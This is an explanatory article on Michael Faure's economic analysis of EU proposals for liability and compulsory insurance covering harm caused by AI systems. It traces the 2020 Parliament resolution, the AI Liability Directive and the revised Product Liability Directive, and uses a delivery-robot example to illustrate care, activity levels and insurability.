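# Michael Faure's economic assessment of the EU's AI liability proposals

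## The EU proposals and Faure's part in the debate

When an AI system injures someone or damages their property, civil liability law determines who pays. In the European Union (EU), most of that law is national. The main exception is a 1985 directive that makes producers liable for defective products. Since 2017, the EU institutions have debated whether these rules still work for software that learns and acts with some autonomy. Michael Faure, professor of law and economics at Maastricht University and Erasmus University Rotterdam, has co-written three papers as part of that debate. Scholars of law and economics judge a legal rule by its effect on social welfare. For accidents, they ask whether the rule leads people to prevent harm at reasonable cost and whether the remaining risk falls on someone able to bear it.

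The first of the three papers, *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (Faure and Li, 2022), appeared in May 2022 and examined whether policymakers had good grounds for wanting to make insurance against AI risks mandatory. Faure wrote it with Shu Li, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki. In September of that year, the two published *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* with Katri Havu, also of Helsinki (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022). They asked how the law should ideally divide liability among the parties behind an AI system, and how far the EU's plans matched that ideal. The most recent paper, *The insurability of AI-related risks* (Li and Faure, 2025), came online on 3 June 2025 and examined whether new EU legislation makes AI risks easier or harder for insurers to cover.

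### Strict and fault-based liability

Suppose a supermarket's delivery robot swerves on the pavement and knocks down a passer-by, who breaks a wrist. The supermarket is the frontend operator because it decides when and where the robot runs and profits from its use. Another company, the developer, built the robot and its software. A third, the backend operator, continuously supplies the map and traffic data the robot needs.

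Under fault-based liability, or negligence, the supermarket pays only if it failed to take the required care, for example by ignoring a software update or using a street market route that the robot could not handle. If the supermarket took that care, the passer-by bears the loss herself. Under strict liability, the supermarket pays whether or not it was careless, though the passer-by must still show that the robot caused her injury.

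Product liability, the regime for producers, is close to strict liability. The developer pays regardless of fault, but only if the robot was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A robot can hurt someone without being defective in this sense.

The choice between the rules matters more for AI than for most machines. Li and colleagues pointed to the number of parties involved, the systems' growing autonomy and the opacity of their decisions. They argued that opacity can add to the accidents in which everyone behaved properly. Under a fault rule, the victim of such an accident recovers nothing. The victim also had no contract with any of the three companies, so she could not have bargained with them over the risk beforehand.

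### The Expert Group and the Parliament's request

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies after a 2018 policy paper. One of the group's two branches, the New Technologies Formation, published its report on 21 November 2019. As Faure and Li summarise it, the group wanted developers to be strictly liable for harm from defects in a new technology, whether the product was physical or digital. Operators were also to be strictly liable if they had a high degree of control over the system and their activity could cause significant harm. Much like Faure, the group reasoned that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it or insure against it most cheaply. Under these rules, the injured passer-by could have claimed against the developer if the robot was defective, and against the supermarket if a court thought pavement robots dangerous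 enough.

The Parliament built on this work, but concentrated on operators. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), with a complete draft regulation attached, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. The resolution was a request for the Commission to propose legislation, made under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and was never law itself. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU legislation.

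The draft regulation divided AI systems into high-risk systems and all others. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, and could avoid liability by proving force majeure but not by proving due diligence. The draft defined high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Its recitals contrast strangers on a public square, who never agreed to the risk, with patients who consent to surgery. A delivery robot on a pavement resembles the first case. Even so, the supermarket would normally have faced strict liability only if the Commission had put such robots on an exhaustive list of high-risk systems. The Parliament wanted the Commission to review that list at least every six months.

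Operators of AI systems not on the list would be liable for fault, but they would be presumed at fault unless they proved otherwise. The supermarket could do so by showing that it had chosen a suitable robot, put it into service properly, monitored it and regularly installed the available updates. Both classes covered harm to life, health, physical integrity and property, as well as significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Frontend and backend operators would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from either.

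The draft also capped what a strictly liable operator had to pay, at €2 million for death or for harm to health or physical integrity, and at €1 million for damage to property or for immaterial harm of the kind just described. Under the second paragraph of Article 5, all victims of the same operation of the same system shared the cap, and each person's share was reduced pro rata if the claims exceeded it. The article's opening wording is less clear, because it refers to "an affected person", which reads like a limit per victim. If a driverless bus injured four people and each had losses of €1 million, each would receive €500,000 from the shared €2 million. The recitals do not fit this well, since they defend a low ceiling on the ground that it concerns a single person's harm. Outside the high-risk class, national law set the amounts instead, so a seriously injured person could in principle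 have received more under the milder rule. An injured person could also still claim against the producer under product liability law.

The Parliament left developers' liability under the 1985 directive, which it asked the Commission to revise. It wanted "producer" to include developers, programmers, service providers and backend operators, and the Commission to decide whether digital content and services counted as products.

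### The AI Act and the two proposals of September 2022

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation on the duties of those who develop and deploy AI systems. Li and colleagues observed that the draft contained no comprehensive liability rules. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it remains a law about safety and fundamental rights. The passer-by with the broken wrist cannot claim damages under the Act alone, although a breach of its safety requirements may help her prove a claim under other rules. The Act has its own class of high-risk systems, separate from the list the Parliament envisaged in 2020. Faure and Li worried early on about how much these texts covered. The draft Act counted logic-based and statistical techniques as AI, and the Parliament's resolution even mentioned "simple statistics", so rules written with self-learning machines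 in mind could apply to a great many ordinary businesses.

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives instead of the single regulation that the Parliament had requested. A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, whereas a directive requires each member state to change its own law.

One of the two was the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022). It covered national claims, mainly fault-based, against any person for any type of damage to any type of victim, including companies. It would have left the conditions of liability to national law and only made them easier to prove, through rebuttable presumptions. The Commission put off strict liability for operators, and the insurance duty that might go with it, to a later review, so the supermarket would have remained liable only for carelessness. The Commission feared that heavier liability would slow innovation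 and the uptake of AI.

The Commission's economic case rested largely on trade. In a 2020 survey of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, liability was the most commonly named external obstacle, cited by 43%. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value, mostly because firms would no longer face diverging national rules. This estimate uses a different standard from Faure's because it does not measure accidents avoided, and harmonised rules can lower the cost of selling across borders without making anyone more careful. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

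### The revised Product Liability Directive

The other proposal became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 14 December 2023. The two institutions signed the text on 23 October 2024, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 18 November. The Parliament had wanted to exempt very small software firms where another business would be liable for the damage. The final text keeps these firms liable to victims, but a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to recover the compensation from them.

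The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes the manufacturer of a defective product or component primarily liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, against the company that handles warehousing and dispatch. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only if they fail to name someone further up the supply chain. Liability does not require fault, but certain defences apply, including the development risk defence, which protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect.

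The most important change for AI is to the definition of "product". The memorandum to the *Implementatiewet richtlijn herziening productaansprakelijkheid*, the Dutch bill implementing the directive, mentions legal uncertainty about this term under the 1985 rules. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device, reaches the user through the cloud or comes as a subscription service. This includes AI systems, whose providers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software from outside commercial activity stays exempt, as does mere information, such as the content of an e-book or bare source code.

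Under the old rules, a producer could escape liability by proving that the defect arose only after the product had reached the market. The directive removes this defence where the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or the system's continued learning. Digital services that a product needs to function, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, count as components if they are within the manufacturer's control, so some backend operators become liable as component makers.

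Only natural persons can claim, and the list of harms is closed. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. Member states may not cap liability for the listed harms, whereas the 2020 resolution included caps. The old €500 threshold for property damage also no longer applies.

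If the robot was defective, the passer-by can therefore recover from its developer for her wrist injury, lost earnings and smashed private phone. The directive gives her no claim against the supermarket unless the supermarket substantially modified the robot. Any other claim against the supermarket as operator still depends on national law, which in most cases requires her to prove fault. The EU has legislated on developers' liability but has left open operators' liability, which was the Parliament's starting point in 2020.

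Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market from that date, while the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. It is unclear how many of the 27 states will be ready. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, a law firm's running record, dates the first national adoption to the start of 2026. By June about a third of the states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a practitioner's blog post of 4 December, reports that the German parliament passed its act on 8 October, while Austria still had only a ministerial draft. A state that misses the deadline can delay the new rules but has little room to change them, because the directive forbids stricter or laxer national provisions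 except where it expressly allows them.

### Which paper addresses which text

Both 2022 papers predate the Commission's two proposals. Faure and Li remarked that none of the plans they discussed had official status yet. Li and colleagues wrote that "only tentative plans have emerged", and last checked their online sources on 25 June 2022, three months before the Commission published. The papers assess the Expert Group's report, the Parliament's resolution, the draft AI Act and the 1985 directive. Applying their arguments to the AI Liability Directive or the revised Product Liability Directive therefore extends them to texts that did not yet exist. This is often reasonable, especially for the arguments on operator liability, because no later EU law has replaced the scheme they criticised.

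Only Li and Faure, writing in 2025, could examine the AI Act and the revised directive as adopted. Their focus was narrower than that of the 2022 liability paper, as they asked how the new rules affect insurability, meaning whether insurers can estimate a risk well enough to cover it at a workable premium. They wrote some months before the first member state transposed the directive, so they had no court decisions or insurance claims under it to study.

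## Who should be strictly liable for harm caused by AI

Li and colleagues answer this question with the standard economic model of accidents, which they take largely from the American legal economist Steven Shavell. The model distinguishes an operator's care from its activity. Care is how cautious the operator is each time, such as whether it checks a robot's sensors before the robot leaves the shop. Activity is how often the operator sends the robot out. A court can find out whether someone checked the sensors, but it can rarely tell whether the tenth trip of the day justified the risk, because that depends on what the trip was worth to the operator.

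### Care, activity and residual risk

Care is at its best level when spending one more euro on precautions would prevent exactly one euro of expected harm. Both fault-based and strict liability can lead an operator to that level. Under fault-based liability, an operator that takes the required care pays no damages, so taking care costs it less than being careless, as long as courts set the requirement correctly. Under strict liability, an operator pays for every accident it causes, so it takes any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

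Some accidents happen even when the operator takes due care. Strict liability leaves this residual risk with the operator, while fault-based liability leaves it with the victim. Only the party that bears the risk has a reason to limit its activity, and Li and colleagues base most of their argument on this point.

In an invented example, a supermarket's delivery robot can make up to six runs a day, each worth less than the one before. Care costs €2 a run and reduces the expected harm from €9 to €4. The supermarket will be careful under both rules, since a careless run would cost it €9 in expected damages, while a careful run would cost €2 under fault-based liability and €6 under strict liability.

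| Run | Value to the supermarket (€) | Value minus care (€) | Value minus care and expected harm (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −5 |

Under fault-based liability, the supermarket ignores the €4 and makes five runs, for a net social value of €6. Under strict liability, it makes only three, and the net social value rises to €10 because the fourth and fifth runs would have done more harm than good.

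If careful runs caused expected harm of only €0.50, the supermarket would make five runs under either rule, so strict liability would add nothing to deterrence. Li and colleagues prefer fault-based liability in such cases because strict liability might discourage useful activities. That does not happen in this example, where the strictly liable supermarket still makes every worthwhile run. It could happen because of factors the simple model omits, such as legal costs or benefits to other people that the supermarket cannot charge for.

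The model also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. With five runs under fault-based liability, the supermarket gains €26 and pedestrians bear expected losses of €20, but only the difference matters in the model. In the low-harm case the two rules rank equally, even though pedestrians go uncompensated under one of them. The model doesn't test the view that businesses should pay for the injuries they cause, whatever the effect on accident numbers.

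Pedestrians also choose their activity level, and if the supermarket pays for every accident, they have no financial reason to avoid streets where robots run. No existing liability rule leads both sides to the right activity level, and Li and colleagues note that splitting the residual loss does not solve the problem either. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more.

Who should be strictly liable also depends on who can bear the risk. A business can usually absorb a large loss better than an injured person can, and it can spread the loss among customers through its prices. But who bears the risk at first matters less when insurance is available, and Li and colleagues choose the liable party on the basis of deterrence.

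### The proposed allocation

Li and colleagues want developers to be strictly liable. Only the developer can accurately judge the benefits and risks of a particular algorithm, so it can usually avoid design risks at the lowest cost. Many developers are also businesses with substantial assets. The same reasoning has long supported strict liability for manufacturers of physical goods, while distributors, who cannot change a product's essential features, are normally liable only when they are at fault. Li and colleagues would limit developers' liability to risks that were foreseeable given the state of the art.

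They also want strict liability for backend operators, whatever the system's risk class. A driverless car depends on data suppliers, cloud hosts, road managers and satellite navigation, and a failure in any of these can cause an accident however careful the person in the car is. They argue that such companies help to create the system as well as operate it, and they think treating them differently from developers would be odd. This is the weakest part of the allocation, because a company that supplies weather data to a robotic lawnmower may leave very little residual risk, and the model then gives no reason to prefer strict liability.

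Li and colleagues favor fault-based liability for frontend operators by default, and strict liability only where the operator's conduct could cause severe harm and the operator has substantial control over the system. As automation increases, the operator makes fewer decisions, so heavy liability may prevent few accidents. The operator can still be at fault for poor maintenance or missed updates.

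Making strict liability depend on control fits poorly with the economic model. A supermarket that cannot steer its robot still decides how many runs the robot makes, and strict liability is meant to influence that decision. If the robot is both dangerous and highly autonomous, the control condition exempts the supermarket from strict liability even though its level of activity may greatly affect the risk of harm.

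Li and colleagues derived all this from theory and earlier literature, without new data. How much real operators would reduce their activity under strict liability is still an open empirical question.

### Their criticisms of the 2020 resolution

Li and colleagues found the European Parliament's resolution inconsistent on backend operators. In paragraph 8, Parliament wanted to count them as producers, which would make them liable without fault for defects in every risk class, but its draft regulation made them strictly liable only for high-risk systems. Paragraph 12 partly resolves the conflict by treating backend operators as operators only where the Product Liability Directive does not cover them. But the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner wrote in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that it remained controversial whether the directive would exclude claims under the new regulation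 or merely apply first.

They also objected to the search for a single best-placed party. The Expert Group wanted to hold whichever operator had more control strictly liable, and the Parliament wanted to divide liability by degree of control. But the supermarket and the mapping company both need incentives, because only the mapping company can correct its maps, however closely the supermarket watches the robot. The objection applies more strongly to the Expert Group, since the Parliament made all operators liable to the victim for the full sum and used control only to divide that sum among them afterwards. The division still affects behaviour. If the supermarket bore only half of the €4 in the illustration, it would make four runs instead of three, unless the mapping company charged it for the other half on each run.

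Li and colleagues' third concern was the scope of "high-risk". The law has traditionally reserved strict liability for a small group of dangerous things, such as nuclear plants and hazardous chemicals. The draft AI Act had a much longer list, written for safety regulation, and they warned that using it to assign liability would make strict liability very broad. They preferred to decide sector by sector whether strict liability should apply, based on evidence about how much control operators have. Separate AI rules could also conflict with national law on dangerous activities, or treat someone hit by a robot differently from someone hit by a human courier.

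### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The Expert Group wanted to abolish the development risk defence for AI, but Li and colleagues were sceptical. A developer cannot take precautions against a danger unknown to science, so liability for it would mostly discourage development, including useful development. They thought the only good reason to abolish the defence was that developers can spread the loss more easily than victims. They therefore saw it mainly as a question of compensation, and suggested separate compensation schemes for such cases.

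This reasoning assumes that the state of knowledge is fixed. Developers hold much of the information about their own systems, and being liable for undiscovered defects gives them an incentive to look for them. The defence removes some of that incentive, although it does not protect a developer if others already knew enough to find the defect.

In the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union kept the defence but extended the relevant period to include the time when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, for example because the manufacturer can still send updates. Suppose a flaw in the delivery robot becomes discoverable a year after sale, while the developer still updates the software. According to recital 52, the developer can no longer rely on the state of scientific knowledge on the day of sale. Article 11 is less clear,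 because it joins the date of sale and the period of control with "or". The longer period fits the view of Li and colleagues, who accepted that scientific knowledge keeps developing and that a developer should bear risks it can reduce through timely updates.

Member states can keep existing national rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. They may also set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, for victims who recover nothing because no one is liable. These schemes resemble the separate mechanism that Li and colleagues recommended, but the directive leaves them optional.

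### Whether operators need strict liability at all

Wagner wanted tighter liability for manufacturers but opposed the Parliament's proposal to make operators strictly liable. He compared the user of a driverless car to a bus passenger, who has no influence on speed or direction and should not pay for a crash. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) likewise observed in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that autonomy shifts control from users towards producers.

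Wagner also responded to the argument about activity levels, saying that a manufacturer that pays for accidents can charge customers by how much they use the product, as motor insurers do. In the illustration, a developer that expects to pay €4 in damages per run could add €4 to a fee for each run. The supermarket would then stop after three runs, as it would if it were strictly liable itself. If the developer sold the robot for a fixed price, the supermarket would still make five runs.

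Such fees are easier to charge for connected products and software subscriptions than for one-off sales. They also work only if the manufacturer bears the residual risk. Product liability requires a defect, and Wagner argued that courts must compare the costs and benefits of safer designs to decide whether a product is defective. A developer whose robot passes this test owes nothing for the remaining accidents and has no expected damages to include in its fee, so Wagner's proposal gives the supermarket no incentive to limit its use of the robot to reduce those accidents.

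The two sides agree on more than the dispute over the resolution suggests. Both accept fault-based liability for ordinary frontend operators, and Wagner would keep existing national strict liability, such as Germany's rules for keepers of cars, which also cover driverless cars. They disagree about whether to add strict liability for dangerous AI systems that an operator still substantially controls. Which side is right depends on how much control operators have and whether manufacturers can charge according to use.

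### General-purpose AI and stand-alone software

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks, including some they were not trained for. Fernandez (2023) argued for the institute in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* that these systems create risks even when developers take proper care, so only strict liability would reduce harmful levels of activity. Li and colleagues make the same argument about developers.

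She added that courts cannot work out what proper care would be. There are no accepted safety standards for general-purpose AI, and even experts struggle to explain particular outputs. If she is right, the economic model is wrong to assume that courts set the required care correctly. When they set it too low, a fault rule produces too little care as well as too much activity.

Fernandez also examined the terms of five large developers. All five supplied their services "as is" and disclaimed most damages, and four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price paid. Small European companies that build on these models could therefore face claims they cannot pass on. She proposed making developers and deployers jointly liable, with rights of recourse between them. Li and colleagues, by contrast, would normally hold a company that merely uses an AI system liable only for fault. They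 would also limit strict liability to foreseeable harm, while Fernandez stressed that general-purpose AI is unpredictable.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence suits large general-purpose models better because it is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Suppose each run of the delivery robot also saves other people €3, for example by keeping a van off the road, and the supermarket receives none of it. The five runs under fault-based liability are then worth €21 to society, and the three runs under strict liability only €19. The disagreement with Fernandez depends largely on whether the uncompensated harm from such models is greater than the benefits their developers cannot charge for. Neither this example nor the 2022 paper can show which is greater.

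By contrast, Bauer and Sisto's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, opposed including stand-alone software in the revised directive, except for critical applications that can cause serious harm. They argued that such software cannot physically injure anyone by itself, that remote updates can readily fix its bugs, and that its developers often cannot control how others integrate it. They feared that insurers could not price the risks of software with countless uses and that some companies would leave the EU market. They cited the Commission's rough estimate that liability insurance premiums would rise by an average of 25% because of the wider scope, the additional types of damage and the easier burden of proof.

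The low-harm version of the illustration supports them up to a point, because strict liability does little for safety when almost no residual risk remains. But a developer of harmless software should also have few damages to pay, so the objection depends on the costs of uncertainty, litigation and insurance. Bauer and Sisto found that legal uncertainty reduces value added, most strongly in technology-intensive industries, but their indices covered many kinds of legal risk and did not isolate strict liability. The claim about physical injury is also weaker for software that controls machines, since a stand-alone route planner can send a robot into a crowd.

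### The cost of insuring the same injury twice

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) challenges the assumption that businesses can spread losses cheaply. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If strict liability makes businesses insure the same injuries again, consumers pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices and may be worse off even if strict liability makes AI safer.

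If strict liability adds €2 a run in insurance and claims costs in the illustration, the supermarket makes only two runs, and their net value falls to €5, compared with €6 under fault-based liability. A large enough safety gain could still outweigh such costs, so the dispute is about which is larger. The overlap may also differ between countries. Under the revised directive, anyone who has taken over the injured person's claim by law or contract can sue, including a health insurer that has already paid for treatment. This moves the loss to the developer instead of covering it twice, but recovering the money also costs money.

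Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that victims' insurance supports the opposite conclusion, at least for physical harm. Health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums to how much someone uses AI products, so their customers have no financial reason to avoid dangerous ones. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. Both Geistfeld and Logue could be right, since Geistfeld's point is about the cost of compensation and Logue's is about prevention.

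A second objection, made in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026), is that an American rule on malfunctions could punish developers for adding safety features. If a developer programs a car not to crash, every crash departs from the developer's stated intention and may count as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". The problem is less direct in the EU, where the test is based on the safety a person is entitled to expect. However, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider any failure to do so.

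### AI agents and the premise of human control

Li and colleagues assumed that AI would not become fully autonomous in the foreseeable future, and that the law should therefore give incentives to the people behind it. By late 2026, AI agents, which choose and carry out many steps towards a goal, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some work in large teams. If the assumption means that a human directs each decision, it is much less accurate now. But people still design agents, decide what they may access and choose how many to run, so there is still a case for giving those people incentives.

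AI agents make the control condition harder to defend. A company can start hundreds of them without directing any one closely, so it has less influence over each action while its activity increases. Under the scheme of Li and colleagues, the company would probably be liable only if it was at fault. Per-use charges could limit the number of runs, as Wagner suggested, but only to the extent that developers bear the cost of accidents.

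Some policymakers may instead prefer to offer companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), ARI's report on harm by AI agents, describes this approach. Audits can lead companies to take more care, but under the economic model they would give a company no reason to run fewer agents.

Agents also make it harder to tell who holds which role, and liability depends on the role. A company that builds a model and hosts it for customers is both developer and backend operator, and is strictly liable in either role. A business that gives another company's model its own instructions and tools is harder to classify. It decides when to use the system, like a frontend operator, but it also shapes what the system can do, like a developer. Li and colleagues would hold it strictly liable as a developer, but normally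 liable only for carelessness as a frontend operator.

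## Whether liability insurance for AI should be compulsory

Strict liability does not help a victim if the liable company cannot pay. The European Parliament's 2020 draft regulation therefore required operators of high-risk AI systems to hold liability insurance. The frontend operator had to insure the system's operation and the backend operator its services, each for the full amounts that victims could claim under the draft. If delivery robots had been on the high-risk list, both the supermarket and the company supplying its map data would have needed a policy.

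Parliament took motor insurance, which EU law already makes compulsory, as its model. It argued that proper cover would help the public trust new technology. It acknowledged that insurers lacked claims data and that high premiums could hold back research. But it expected a purely market-led scheme to produce uniform, overpriced policies and encourage operators to buy the cheapest one, so it asked the Commission to develop better products with the insurance industry. It opposed a publicly funded EU compensation fund but would let member states set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as an accident whose losses far exceeded the caps on liability.

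Faure and Li replied in 2022 that compulsory insurance is justified only where an AI system could cause serious harm and the liable party might be unable to pay for it. They thought the Expert Group had come closer to this view than Parliament had, because it linked compulsory insurance to harm so frequent or severe that operators would probably be unable to compensate victims themselves. They also doubted that insurers could supply the cover.

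### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance depends on pooling risks. A supermarket cannot know whether its robot will injure someone this year, but an insurer that covers thousands of similar robots can predict the total number of injuries fairly well. This works only if the pool is large enough and the risks in it are similar enough.

The insurer must also estimate how likely an accident is and how much it would cost. Multiplying the two gives the actuarially fair premium, which just covers the expected claims. Insurers have few past claims to learn from when a technology is new. Models can fill part of the gap, but insurers that are unsure of either number tend to add a surcharge. An operator that considers its system safe may then find the price unreasonable.

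Insurers also need legal certainty. Even a well-understood robot is hard to insure when nobody knows whether the supermarket, the developer or the mapping company will have to pay. Faure and Li thought some EU plans would make this worse. One was to compensate significant immaterial harm, such as discrimination by an online advertising system. Another was to abolish the development risk defence, which would have left insurers covering dangers that science could not yet detect.

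Two further problems arise because insurers know less than their customers. Adverse selection means that insurance attracts the riskiest customers, which raises premiums and drives safer customers away. Moral hazard means that people take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers respond by charging riskier customers more and raising premiums after claims, but this requires information about each customer's behaviour. Faure and Li expected that information to be very expensive to obtain for digital risks.

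### Insolvency as the ground for compulsion

Many businesses buy liability insurance voluntarily because they fear a ruinous claim. A company with few assets has less reason to do so. If it causes more harm than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss, so it has no reason to buy cover for more than its assets are worth.

Suppose a firm has €1 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million in injuries. A precaution costing €30,000 a year would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from €100,000 to €50,000 a year, so the precaution is worth taking for society. But the firm can lose no more than its €1 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from €10,000 to €5,000, and it would not take the precaution. It would not do so under a fault rule either, because carelessness would still cost it only €10,000 a year on average.

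If the law makes the firm insure the full €10 million, and the insurer charges a fair premium that reflects the precaution, the premium falls by €50,000 when the firm takes it. The firm now gains €20,000 by being careful. The result depends on how much cover the law requires and on what the insurer can observe:

| Insurance arrangement | Firm's yearly saving from the precaution (€) | Does a €30,000 precaution pay? |
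|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5,000 | No |
| €2 million of cover, liability capped at €2 million | 10,000 | No |
| €2 million of cover, liability unlimited | 15,000 | No |
| €10 million of cover, premium reflects the precaution | 50,000 | Yes |
| €10 million of cover, same premium with or without it | 0 | No |

Parliament's scheme combined compulsory cover with a €2 million cap on liability for personal injury, a combination Faure and Li considered unnecessary. A cap can weaken both compensation and deterrence, and lawmakers can instead leave liability unlimited and limit only the sum that a company must insure. In the illustration, this is an improvement, but the precaution pays only once compulsory cover exceeds €5 million, so a low insurance requirement could leave much of the problem in place.

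Faure and Li's main objection was that "high-risk" does not mean "likely to cause insolvency". The draft AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk because it could harm people's dignity, but a company using it would not necessarily face claims too large to pay. A restaurant owner could afford to replace a guest's dress ruined by a serving robot, but perhaps not to compensate several guests it burned. The case for compulsory insurance is clearest for cars, because they can do great damage and many drivers have little money.

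The recruitment example came from the draft AI Act, not Parliament's separate list, so it does not prove that Parliament would have required recruiters to insure. The example is also open to doubt on the facts, because one hiring tool can assess thousands of applicants, and such software is already the subject of a class action in the United States, *Mobley v. Workday*. Whether such claims could bankrupt a smaller company is an empirical question, and Faure and Li wanted lawmakers to treat it as one.

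### Conditions for a duty

If the law accepts only insurance, a company that no insurer will cover has to stop operating. Faure and Li warned that this would turn insurers into "de facto licensors of AI" and could stifle innovation. They wanted any insurance requirement to allow other forms of financial security, as other regimes do. The nuclear liability conventions accept insurance or other financial security, and the Commission's guidance on carbon storage lists escrow accounts, bank guarantees and letters of credit.

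Organisations that face new and specialised risks often rely on such alternatives. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid from its own resources. Some large companies set up their own insurance companies, called captives. Shipowners cover one another's liabilities through mutual associations known as P&I Clubs, and many hospitals share the cost of malpractice claims. Members of such pools often know the risk better than an outside insurer and have a reason to watch each other. Faure and Li suggested that hospitals could cover a fatal mistake by a diagnostic robot in the same way.

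The criticism of Parliament was slightly overstated. Article 4 of its draft also accepted existing compulsory cover and "voluntary corporate insurance funds", provided they covered the same amounts, though it did not mention bank guarantees. The alternatives help some firms more than others. BP could pay because it was rich, but the firm in the illustration has no €10 million to set aside. It would need a guarantee or a pool, and a bank or the pool's other members would have as little data as an insurer. Faure and Li accepted that self-insurance fails when a company has too few assets, and that someone would have to check whether it has enough.

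They also wanted lawmakers to confirm that enough cover is available before making it compulsory. The firm in the illustration pays €80,000 a year for the precaution and a fair premium, which is what its activity costs society. If it earns €100,000 before these costs, it should continue. But if insurers add a €40,000 surcharge because they know little about the risk, its costs will rise to €120,000 and it will close, and society will lose a useful business.

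Finally, they wanted compulsory insurance to be decided separately for each technology, based on evidence of serious harm and likely insolvency. They found it striking that Parliament would require insurance for AI, which had hardly any loss data, when the EU had no general duty to insure against environmental damage, which often bankrupts the polluter. But requiring such evidence is demanding for a new technology, because the evidence may come from accidents whose victims have already gone unpaid.

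### One policy for each activity

Parliament's draft would have made both frontend and backend operators insure, although they were jointly liable for the same harm. Faure and Li thought this would raise costs for no good reason. They preferred to require insurance only from the party that controls the activity, as motor insurance rules require cover for each vehicle.

Under that model, the pedestrian with the broken wrist would claim directly from the delivery robot's insurer. The insurer could not reject her claim on the ground that the supermarket had broken a term of its policy. If faulty map data caused the accident, the insurer would pay her first and then try to recover the money from the mapping company. Driverless cars already fit this system in most countries, so the victim of a crash does not have to find out whether the owner, the software developer or the road manager was to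 blame. Faure and Li conceded that insurers could still refuse to cover such cars or charge prohibitive premiums. They added that a guarantee fund might have to pay where nobody can tell which AI system caused the damage.

A recital in Parliament's draft also mentions linking insurance to the product instead of the responsible person, but the binding article places the duty to insure on operators.

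The model of compulsory motor insurance works best for things that authorities can count. A city could register delivery robots and check that each has a policy. Doing this for software agents would be much harder, because a company can start and stop hundreds of them.

### The insurance industry's objections

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, similarly argued in January 2025 that it would be difficult to identify who has to insure, because there is no register of AI operators comparable to the vehicle registers. The federation opposed the AI Liability Directive, under which the Commission was to review the case for compulsory insurance five years after transposition. It argued that compulsory insurance works only when the risks are sufficiently similar and the market has enough data, competition, willing insurers and reinsurance (insurance for insurers).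 In its view, AI met none of these conditions, and compulsory insurance could raise premiums and hamper new insurance products.

Faure and Li agree with much of this but reach a different conclusion. Insurance Europe wanted insurers to remain free to choose their customers and terms, whatever the review found. Faure and Li would require a company to insure if its insolvency would leave victims unpaid. Insurance Europe does not address this problem in its objections. It also has a commercial interest, since it represents companies that collect about 95% of European premium income. Compulsory insurance would bring these companies customers, but it might also oblige them to accept risks they would rather refuse.

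The federation also feared that insured companies would take fewer precautions because they could count on the insurer to pay, but Faure and Li expected insurers to counter this by setting conditions and adjusting premiums. In the illustration, full cover makes the precaution worthwhile if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken it, and otherwise removes the firm's last reason to take it.

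### What insurers covered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

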